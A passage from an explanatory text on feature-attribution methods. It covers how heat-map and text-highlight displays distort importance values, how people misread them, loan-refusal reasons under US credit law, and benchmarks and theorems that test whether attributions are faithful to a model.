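The most obvious way to set brightness, giving the largest value full brightness and scaling the others in proportion, can leave most pixels too dark to see because a few often have far larger values than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this by applying Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a fireboat. Only about 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7 percent of the total attribution. A viewer could see the water jets on the left but not those on the right or the boat itself. Across 63 images and three methods, about 150,000 of a million pixels would have to be visible to cover 80 percent of the total.

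The usual remedy is *clipping*, which shows every value above a limit as if it equalled the limit. In the fireboat map, some of the pixels that held the top 75 percent of the positive attribution had values 25 times smaller than the maximum. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, such a pixel has a brightness of about 10 and looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1 percent of pixels exceed, reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible. But it also made the top 1 percent of pixels look the same, although the largest value was five times the limit.

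The table shows how different displays render four pixels with values of 40, 8, −8 and 1. The percentages are brightness. Positive values are red and negative values are blue.

| Display | 40 | 8 | −8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 100% red | 20% red | 20% blue | 2.5% red |
| Absolute values | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Positive values only | 100% | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Signed, clipped at 8 | 100% red | 100% red | 100% blue | 12.5% red |

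In the first row, one pixel seems to have determined the result. In the last row, the evidence for and against the label looks more balanced than it is.

Clipping can affect whether a saliency map shows signs of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network's correct diagnosis of severe diabetic eye disease from a photograph of a retina. Without clipping, the map omitted many of the small bleeds and swollen vessels that specialists look for. Two eye doctors preferred the clipped version because it showed these signs. Their preference concerns one image and would not have revealed whether the network relied on something they didn't expect.

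Some displays delete every value below a threshold. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) took absolute values, blurred the maps slightly, scaled them and kept only the top 1 percent of values for brain scans and the top 5 percent for ordinary photographs. The researchers chose these thresholds because, in nearly all cases, they gave the highest scores when the maps were compared with regions known to be relevant. Scores for maps processed this way therefore depend partly on the threshold as well as on the explanation method.

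#### Scaling each map to its own maximum

Software usually scales each map separately, so that its largest value appears at full brightness. Two maps can therefore look equally strong even if the largest value is 0.01 in one and 10 in the other. Rudin's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, and separate scaling would have hidden any difference in strength between them.

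Tětková and colleagues recommend using one scale for all the maps from a method, with its limit at the 99th percentile of their combined values. But if that scale ends at 10, a map whose values are no larger than 0.01 looks blank, because 0.01 is less than one of the 255 brightness levels. The viewer can tell that the values are small but can't see where they are. Showing the map a second time on its own scale would solve this, provided that a legend gives both scales.

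Scaling each map separately can be deliberate. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares explanation methods on different kinds of image network, takes absolute values and stretches every map to run from 0 to 1. This makes it possible to compare where the methods place importance despite their different units, but not how much importance they assign or whether it is positive or negative.

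Stretching also works badly when a map has outliers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that everything in such a map can seem about equally important. If one pixel has a value of 1,000 and the others lie between 0 and 10, the others all end up in the lowest 1 percent of the scale.

#### Enlarging and colouring

Grad-CAM and many methods for vision transformers produce a coarse grid that software enlarges to the size of the photograph. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes a typical procedure for transformers: set negative values to zero, divide by the 99th percentile, enlarge the grid by interpolating smoothly between cells, and limit the results to the range from 0 to 1. If two neighbouring cells have values of 0 and 1 and their centres are 16 pixels apart, the pixel halfway between them gets a value of about 0.5, although the explanation method never computed a value for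 that pixel. The enlarged map fades gradually towards the edge of an object, and a viewer may believe that importance fades in the same way.

Some software also cleans up detailed maps. Sundararajan and colleagues fill small holes in the highlighted areas and remove isolated specks, which makes shapes easier to recognise. They acknowledge that a network may rely on a speckled texture, which this cleanup would remove, and suggest letting users control the cleanup separately.

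The same colour can have opposite meanings in different heat maps. In the common scheme that Ancona and colleagues describe, red marks features that raise the output, but Tětková and colleagues use red for negative values and green for positive ones. Red and green are also hard to tell apart for many colour-blind people. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes an experiment on whether a colour scale designed for accessibility helps people with visual impairments to use heat maps.

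The type of display also significantly affected people's judgements in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), where participants judged whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. They saw the maps as continuous heat maps, contour lines, or masks that only divide the image into important and unimportant areas, and the range of values on display also varied. People were more willing to accept a map that extended beyond the object than one that covered too little of it, and they preferred maps whose values were nearly all high or low. A designer could therefore probably make a map seem better just by lowering the threshold until the highlighted area covers the whole object.

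### Highlighted text

Language models often split a word into several tokens, while readers expect one colour per word. Suppose the three pieces of "unforgettable" have values of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, and "slow", a single token, has 0.5.

| Rule for merging | "unforgettable" | "slow" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.5 | "unforgettable" |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.5 | "slow" |
| Largest piece | 0.4 | 0.5 | "slow" |

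Summing the values of a word's pieces is the natural choice for contributions because it preserves completeness, but it tends to give larger values to words with many pieces, which are often rare words or names. Averaging avoids this, but a piece with a strong effect then counts for less if the software splits its word into more parts.

Readers can misjudge the colours even when every word is coloured correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short English reviews each, with words highlighted in shades of red. They asked how important one of the words was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. They assigned the shades at random, so a word's colour did not depend on its length or meaning. If people had judged importance by colour alone, these properties would not have affected the ratings.

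Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but not the only one:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight characters. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it stand out.
- Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated what mattered to themselves.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

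One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter. A model may well rely on punctuation, and this participant would have missed that.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and Integrated Gradients values instead of random ones. Word length had an effect in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study, so the evidence for position is much weaker.

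In the third study, some explanations used bars of equal width above the words instead of coloured backgrounds. With the bars, word length no longer affected the ratings, but most other distortions remained. The researchers also adjusted the colours to cancel the expected errors, using stronger colours for words that people underrate. This removed the drift over time but created a new distortion related to word length. Adjusted colours also no longer match the computed values, so someone who reads them correctly gets the wrong numbers.

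The colours of neighbouring words can also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people similar questions about sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a strongly highlighted "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly highlighted neighbour outside the phrase tended to make a word seem less important by contrast. When the colours showed SHAP values, neighbours also had an effect, but its direction followed a different pattern. These effects were much smaller than that of the word's own colour. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should show values for single words at all. Showing phrases instead would require a rule for merging words, and again a choice between summing and averaging their values.

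### Grouping columns and averaging over people

The way a table divides information into columns can affect the ranking. Suppose a lender stores payment history in five columns that each contribute −1 to an applicant's score, while income contributes −3. Income ranks first in a chart of individual columns. If the lender adds up the five columns, payment history ranks first with −5. Adding absolute values instead would make a group seem important even if its effects cancel. For example, two columns with +3 and −3 would total 6 instead of 0.

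With Shapley values, it also matters whether features are grouped before or after the calculation. Suppose a model adds 6 points only if an applicant has a guarantor, collateral and savings, and the baseline applicant has none of them. Each feature gets 2 points, so adding the values for guarantor and collateral gives 4 for "security" and leaves 2 for savings. If the software instead treats guarantor and collateral as one feature from the start, security and savings each get 3, because both are necessary. The values add up to 6 either way, but a chart would show security as twice as important as savings if the features are grouped afterwards, and equally important if they are grouped first.

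To describe a model's general behaviour, software usually combines the local values of many people into one number per column. The choice of statistic can completely change the order. Consider three features:

| Feature | Mean | Mean absolute value | Range | Share of people for whom it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: +5 for half, −5 for the other half | 0 | 5 | 10 | 99% |
| B: +100 for 1% of people, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
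| C: +2 for everyone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Feature C ranks first by mean, A by mean absolute value, and B by range. The mean is a poor measure of how much a model uses a feature because positive and negative values cancel. The mean absolute value fixes this but ranks B last, although B strongly affects the predictions for a few people. If B were a rare medical condition, a doctor who saw only this average could conclude that the model hardly used it.

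For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten experienced users of explanation software, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute value, the default in the SHAP package. They compared this ranking with three others, based on the full range of a feature's values, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and how often the feature is among a person's top three.

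The first model used US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain had a mean absolute value of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gain was in the top three for only 20 percent of people, while hours worked was in the top three for 34 percent.

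The second model estimated people's risk of death from health records. The importance values for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only those for the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore strongly affected the predictions for a sizeable group, while a few outliers may have caused the large range for the red cell count.

Seven of the ten users then examined one of these models, first with the usual ranking and later with all four. Five said they would investigate features whose rank changed between the charts. One found patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably a missing or mistyped measurement. The extra rankings made users less certain that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues consider this an improvement because the single ranking had made users overconfident. Users also worried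 about how long comparing four charts would take. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the model for longer.

### Turning values into sentences

A sentence such as "the words 'dull' and 'slow' mattered most" is easier to read than a heat map, but somebody has to decide which values to mention. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of writing such sentences. In the first, a program selects words or phrases with high values and inserts them into fixed templates. In the second, GPT-3.5 receives the text with a value after each word and writes an explanation in its own words.

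Ten people with a background in computational linguistics tried to guess a classifier's output from the text and an explanation, then rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and news articles into four topics. All the explanations except a separate set of highlighted extracts used the same Integrated Gradients values.

| Measure | Heat map | Template | GPT-3.5 |
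|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct guesses, news | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness, reviews | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Helpfulness, news | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| Ease of understanding, reviews | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding, news | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People rated GPT-3.5's explanations highest for both kinds of text, although for news they guessed worse with those explanations than with heat maps or templates.

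The explanations from GPT-3.5 also misreported the values. One turned "good premise" into "bad premise". Another described "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest values in the article. A negative value meant that a word counted against the predicted label, but GPT-3.5 interpreted negative values correctly only 72.5 percent of the time for reviews. When the label was "negative sentiment", it sometimes treated them as evidence for the label. It always interpreted them correctly for the news articles, where no label contained the word "negative".

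GPT-3.5 also tended to leave out words that seem unimportant to people, such as "the" or "of", even when they had high values. To measure such omissions, Feldhus and colleagues define an explanation's *coverage* as the share of the total absolute value that belongs to the words it mentions. If three words have values of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, an explanation that mentions the first two has a coverage of 90 percent. Coverage doesn't measure whether the explanation gets the signs right, so that needs a separate check.

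Templates can't invent or reverse a value, but participants found them repetitive and wanted more context. GPT-3.5 added context, such as why a word might suggest business news. This came from its general knowledge and not from the importance values, so it may have nothing to do with how the classifier works. The study used the March 2023 version, and current language models would probably copy words and signs more reliably. A simple program could also compare every word and sign in the explanation with the original values. Checking the added reasons is much harder, because the values contain no information about them.

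### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, converting numbers into words can have legal consequences. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines how this requirement works when a machine learning model makes the decision.

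Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulation doesn't require any particular method of choosing reasons. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

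Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application:

1. Group related columns into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant's profile as the baseline.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors with Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse.
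4. Name the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

The notice contains no amounts, so its content depends entirely on which factors it lists. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
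|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure, even if it is wrong. The problem arises when the software divides a joint effect in half and then drops both halves because they fall below the cut-off. The Shapley values themselves are correct and accurately reported.

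Grouping can change the result again. If the lender treated credit history and credit use as a single factor, that factor would get all 4 points and come first in the notice.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in others, as occlusion did with "1 OR 1". If the model adds 4 points when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad for this applicant, both would get zero and neither would appear in the notice.

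Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. They point out that the notices are meant both to discourage discrimination, by making lenders state the real basis of a decision, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. Dividing the joint effect seems hard to defend for the second purpose, because an applicant needs to know what to check or change. The same purpose supports a baseline close to the lender's approval threshold. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a baseline, although their example uses a more favourable profile.

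A lender could reduce the problem by looking for large joint effects before shortening the list. The lender could then list "short credit history combined with high credit use" in the notice, which is more accurate than leaving out both. This would not tell the applicant that fixing one would be enough, but it would draw attention to the right part of the record.

### Making two explanations comparable

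For two explanations from the same method, with the same baseline and output, a few display rules would make a comparison fair:

- Merge pixels, word pieces or columns into the same units, in the same way, before ranking them.
- Use one colour scale for both maps, with a neutral colour at zero and a legend that gives the numbers and their unit. If the display clips values, state the limit.
- State what share of the total absolute value is visible. A viewer who knew that the fireboat map showed only 7.7 percent would not have concluded that the rest of the boat was irrelevant.
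- For a global chart, use the same people and the same statistic, and show how much the values vary between people.
- For a short list, print the values on both sides of the cut-off, so that readers can see whether the last feature included barely beat the first one left out.

Values from different methods may have different units. In the loan example, a sensitivity of 2 points per year and a contribution of 4 points can't sensibly share a colour scale, but readers can still compare the order of the features. To combine maps from several methods, Tětková and colleagues keep the order of the pixels in each map but replace the values so that every map has the same bell-shaped distribution, with an average of zero. This lets them average the maps without one method dominating, but zero no longer means "no effect". If every pixel in a map originally had a positive value, about half would be negative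 after the conversion, so a display of the result should not use the colours that normally stand for evidence against the label.

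## Do the values match what the model does?

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for a given input, whether or not it looks plausible. Anyone can check this by hand for the lender's formula, but for a large neural network there are usually no known correct values to compare the explanation with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that people who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

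Researchers test the values by checking for results they would expect if the values were right. Removing the highest-ranked features should make the model's predictions worse than removing others does, and scrambling a network's parameters should change the map. If someone builds a network that has to rely on a certain patch of an image, the map should mark that patch.

### Deleting and inserting features

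A *deletion curve* shows how the model's score for the original label changes as the software removes features from the whole input one after another, most important first. With a good ranking, the score falls early, so the area under the curve is small. An *insertion curve* shows how the score changes as the software restores the features in the same order to an empty or blurred input. With a good ranking, the score rises early, so the area is large.

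For the small model f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, there are only two possible rankings:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 6 | 2.67 |
| x₂ first | 6, 2, 0 | 2.67 | 0, 0, 6 | 2 |

Both curves give a better score when x₁ is ranked first, but they depend only on the order of the features, not on the size of their values. Occlusion (6 and 4), LIME (5 and 3) and Shapley values (4 and 2) all rank x₁ first, so they get identical curves.

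In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network, alongside the image network, to produce maps that do well on these curves. In their method, Ra-NEM, the second network takes the image network's internal activations as input and outputs a map in one pass. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels of a photograph, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise. It then adjusts the second network so that the image network, which stays fixed, still gives its original label a high probability.

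Møller and colleagues scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area, averaged over four image networks. Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE (which hides random parts of the image), 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Ra-NEM came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG-16.

Ra-NEM should do well on this test because it was trained with the same two fills that the scoring used for missing pixels, zeros and blur. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence about how the networks treat ordinary photographs. The scores also depend on the fill. For one network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when both curves used zeros and 0.261 when both used blur, although it stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients either way.

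#### What a falling score can mean

A photograph with most of its pixels missing is an off-distribution input. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of such inputs on a network that correctly labelled 76.68 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to label them, but the original network couldn't use it.

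A steep deletion curve can therefore occur because the altered photographs are strange, even if the ranking is poor. Hooker and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. Accuracy still fell quickly when they kept the original model. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy didn't fall until 75 percent of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

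### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute a map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10 percent of each photograph's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training photographs, and measure their average accuracy on the altered test photographs.
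4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels.

A method is best if removing the features it ranks highest lowers accuracy the most. The baselines include a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

On all three photograph collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad didn't beat it either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

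The retraining test does not show that an Integrated Gradients map describes a network worse than random numbers do, because the map explains the original network and the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Suppose a model uses x₂ and ignores x₃, an exact copy of x₂. A faithful explanation ranks x₂ high, but removing x₂ does not lower a retrained model's accuracy, because that model can learn to use x₃. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the copies are removed, which is one reason to test several levels of removal.

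Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical. If a map's high values are scattered, most of the removed pixels still have a similar neighbour in the image. Removing pixels can delete a whole object when the high values are concentrated in one solid area. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, but left the reason for future work.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested whether the shape of the removed area is enough to explain a good score. They compared two random rankings on photographs of birds, one that removes scattered pixels and one that removes a single rectangle:

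| Share of the photograph removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither ranking contains any information about a network, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as much the better explanation.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from various methods before removing pixels. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a later variant called ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring it level with the two best methods.

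In an example from a proof by Song and colleagues, each input is two coin flips, and the label always equals the first. One explanation method marks the first flip for some models and the second for others. Suppose someone replaces its maps with a fixed map that always marks the first flip. A model retrained without that flip has no information about the label, so the fixed map gets the best possible score, even though it is the same for every model.

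ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when the marked pixels are removed, which is closer to predictive importance than to functional importance. It still gives reason for caution about deletion curves.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing maps by replacing a network's parameters with random numbers instead of removing features. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. They started with the layer nearest the output, worked down to the layer nearest the pixels, and compared the maps at each stage.

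When the network's parameters were replaced with random values, starting from the top layers, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did, even when every parameter was random. Results were mixed for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when only absolute values were compared. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looked only at brightness, which shows absolute values, could have mistaken a map from the randomized network for a sensible explanation.

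In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps that failed its tests to the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph without using any network. Those outlines can look like a good explanation because they often belong to the object that the network names, but a person debugging the network would learn nothing from them.

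#### Criticism of the checks

A method can pass these randomization checks without being faithful to the model. A map of fresh random noise would pass, because it changes completely every time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible result on SSIM, one of the similarity measures in the original study. Gradient maps of deep networks are naturally noisy, so the plain gradient has an advantage unrelated to its accuracy.

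Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it, whether the upper layers are trained or random. They kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest and found that areas such as the lake and the grass stayed unimportant. In ResNet-34, whose layers have connections that bypass them, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the original scores, and similar outputs should have similar explanations.

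In their own test, which blurred patches of photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This reverses their ranking under randomisation. The result doesn't settle which ranking is right, because altering photographs without retraining the model has the problem Hooker and colleagues identified, although blurring probably makes it less severe than grey squares would.

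Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between trained and random networks' maps to the test images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for either network to respond to, so accurate maps for the two could look alike. They therefore made pictures with more than one object. In one experiment, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. The plain gradient did the same.

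This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned, but it is little help in interpreting a map of an ordinary photograph of one object. If the map would look the same for a scrambled network, a highlighted object is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise it. Failing the check is therefore informative about that use of a map, but we learn very little from a pass, and the checks are a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

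### Planting the right answer

The espresso experiment works because Yona and Greenfeld knew what the map should show. The network could only be accurate if it used one of the two objects. Other researchers have also ensured they knew the correct answer in advance, by training a network to depend on something they planted.

For a 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues hid triggers in an image network, such as a small patch that makes the network give a label the researchers chose whenever the patch appears in a photograph. Because the trigger determines the output, a faithful map should highlight it. Nearly all of the methods they tested failed to beat a blank map, even though the methods were given photographs that contained the trigger.

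If the score averages the error over all pixels, a blank map can score better than an informative one. Suppose a patch covers 5 percent of a photograph, and the correct map is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map that marks the patch perfectly but gives every other pixel a value of 0.1 has a higher average error, 0.095, although a viewer would spot the patch immediately. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that the maps assign a lot of importance to the wrong pixels, but weaker evidence that nobody could use them to find a trigger.

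Planted answers also depend on what the researcher counts as correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, from April 2026, criticises popular methods for giving importance to *suppressors*, features with no statistical link to the quantity that the model predicts. Suppose a scale shows a person's weight plus a random error, and a second sensor measures only the error. A model can recover the true weight by subtracting the second reading from the first, so it needs the second reading even though that reading has no statistical link to weight.

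If the scale shows 75 and the sensor shows 5, the contributions against a baseline of zero are +75 and −5. Gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give the sensor reading a nonzero value. This would mislead someone using importance values to find which measurements are related to weight. But the −5 correctly describes the model, because changing the sensor reading changes the output. A benchmark that counts it as an error tests whether importance values reveal associations in the data, which is a different question from whether they are faithful to the model.

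Results from a network with a planted trigger may not carry over to ordinary networks. The trigger creates one strong, unusual dependency, while an ordinary network may combine hundreds of weak ones. A method that can't find the trigger has failed an easy case, but finding it doesn't show that the method will work on harder ones.

### Instability and manipulation

Early work on attacks gave people another reason to doubt the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could greatly alter its saliency map without changing the network's label. Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that looked fair when explained with LIME and SHAP, because the models made unbiased predictions on the altered copies of the inputs that those methods use.

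The models that Slack and colleagues built produce explanations that are wrong about real cases, so an auditor who receives an explanation from an interested party has to consider that it may be wrong too. An unstable map, by contrast, may still be accurate. If the network's gradient changes a lot between two nearly identical photographs, an accurate gradient map has to change as well. But neither map describes how the network handles such photographs in general.

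A network's saliency maps can vary even when nobody attacks it. *Signal or noise?*, a March 2026 study of networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity, compared networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. All of them were accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task in which only a few parts of the recording should matter, it was 0.57. Such maps are a weak basis for discovering which parts of a heartbeat indicate a disease, since another training run might produce maps that highlight different parts.

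*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this kind of variation is unavoidable when features are closely related. As with the copied column, one model may rely on x₂ and an equally accurate one on its copy x₃. A faithful ranking puts x₂ above x₃ for the first model and below it for the second, while a stable ranking is the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, and then it isn't complete. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the values add up.) The proof has been checked by computer.

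To learn about the data, it would be reasonable to average the importance values over many trained models and report x₂ and x₃ as tied. That answer would be wrong for someone who has to explain a decision by the one model a lender uses, because they need values that are faithful to that model, even if those values are less stable.

### What the impossibility theorem says

Even a correct and stable importance value may not answer the reader's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a reader who uses a value to predict how the output would change if that feature moved slightly from its current value. For example, an applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would help, or a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

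The theorem has conditions on the explanation method, the baseline and the model:

- The method satisfies completeness and a property they call linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were explained alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the reader cares about.
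- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes models that behave in the specified way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, take any two behaviours that the reader wants to tell apart, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". The reader may use any rule that turns the importance value into a verdict. Then

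sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here, sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among all models with one behaviour, and specificity is the lowest such probability among all models with the other. "No better than random guessing" means that the two add up to at most 1. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and someone who always answers "rises" gets 1 + 0 = 1.

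A model with a single feature is enough to see why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. Completeness then forces every such method to give the feature the value f(1) − f(0). Here are four models made of straight pieces:

| Model | Output for x up to 0.5 | Output for x above 0.5 | Importance value at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | Rises |
| B | 3x | 2 − x | 1 | Falls |
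| C | 2x | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 1 − x | x | 0 | Rises |

Models A, B and C have the same importance value but respond differently to a small increase in the feature. If a rule says "rises" with probability p when the value is 1, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy on the two is one half whatever p is. Models A and D are identical near the input but have different values because they differ at the baseline. A positive value therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and the output can still depend on a feature whose value is zero.

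The same construction works with more features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any importance value, some model in the class has both.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't imply that importance values are random, or that a reader will be wrong half the time with a given network. All the methods it covers give the correct answer for a linear model. Each value in the table also correctly measures the difference in output between x = 0 and x = 1. The error is in using that difference to predict what happens just above or below x = 1.

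But people do use the values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

They also tested whether real networks behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each feature they tested, they ran the network on 20 copies of an input with slightly different values of that feature and treated the results as the correct answers. They then used the importance values to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

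The gradient has an advantage here because it would give slopes of 1, −1, 0 and 1 for the four models in the table, all correct for a very small change. Over larger changes the slope can vary, so the gradient can fail too.

#### Testing the behaviour directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether missed payments affect an applicant's score, the lender doesn't need an explanation method and can change the number of missed payments from four to three and see whether the score changes.

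For a continuous feature, the tester tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one and reports a dependency if the output ever changes by more than ε. This test never reports a dependency that doesn't exist. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting a real one is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model give a probability of about 92 percent. The number of runs needed rises steeply for combinations of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90 percent. Testing a whole photograph this way is impractical unless someone already suspects a particular region. An importance map can help identify a region to test directly.

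### When measures of faithfulness disagree

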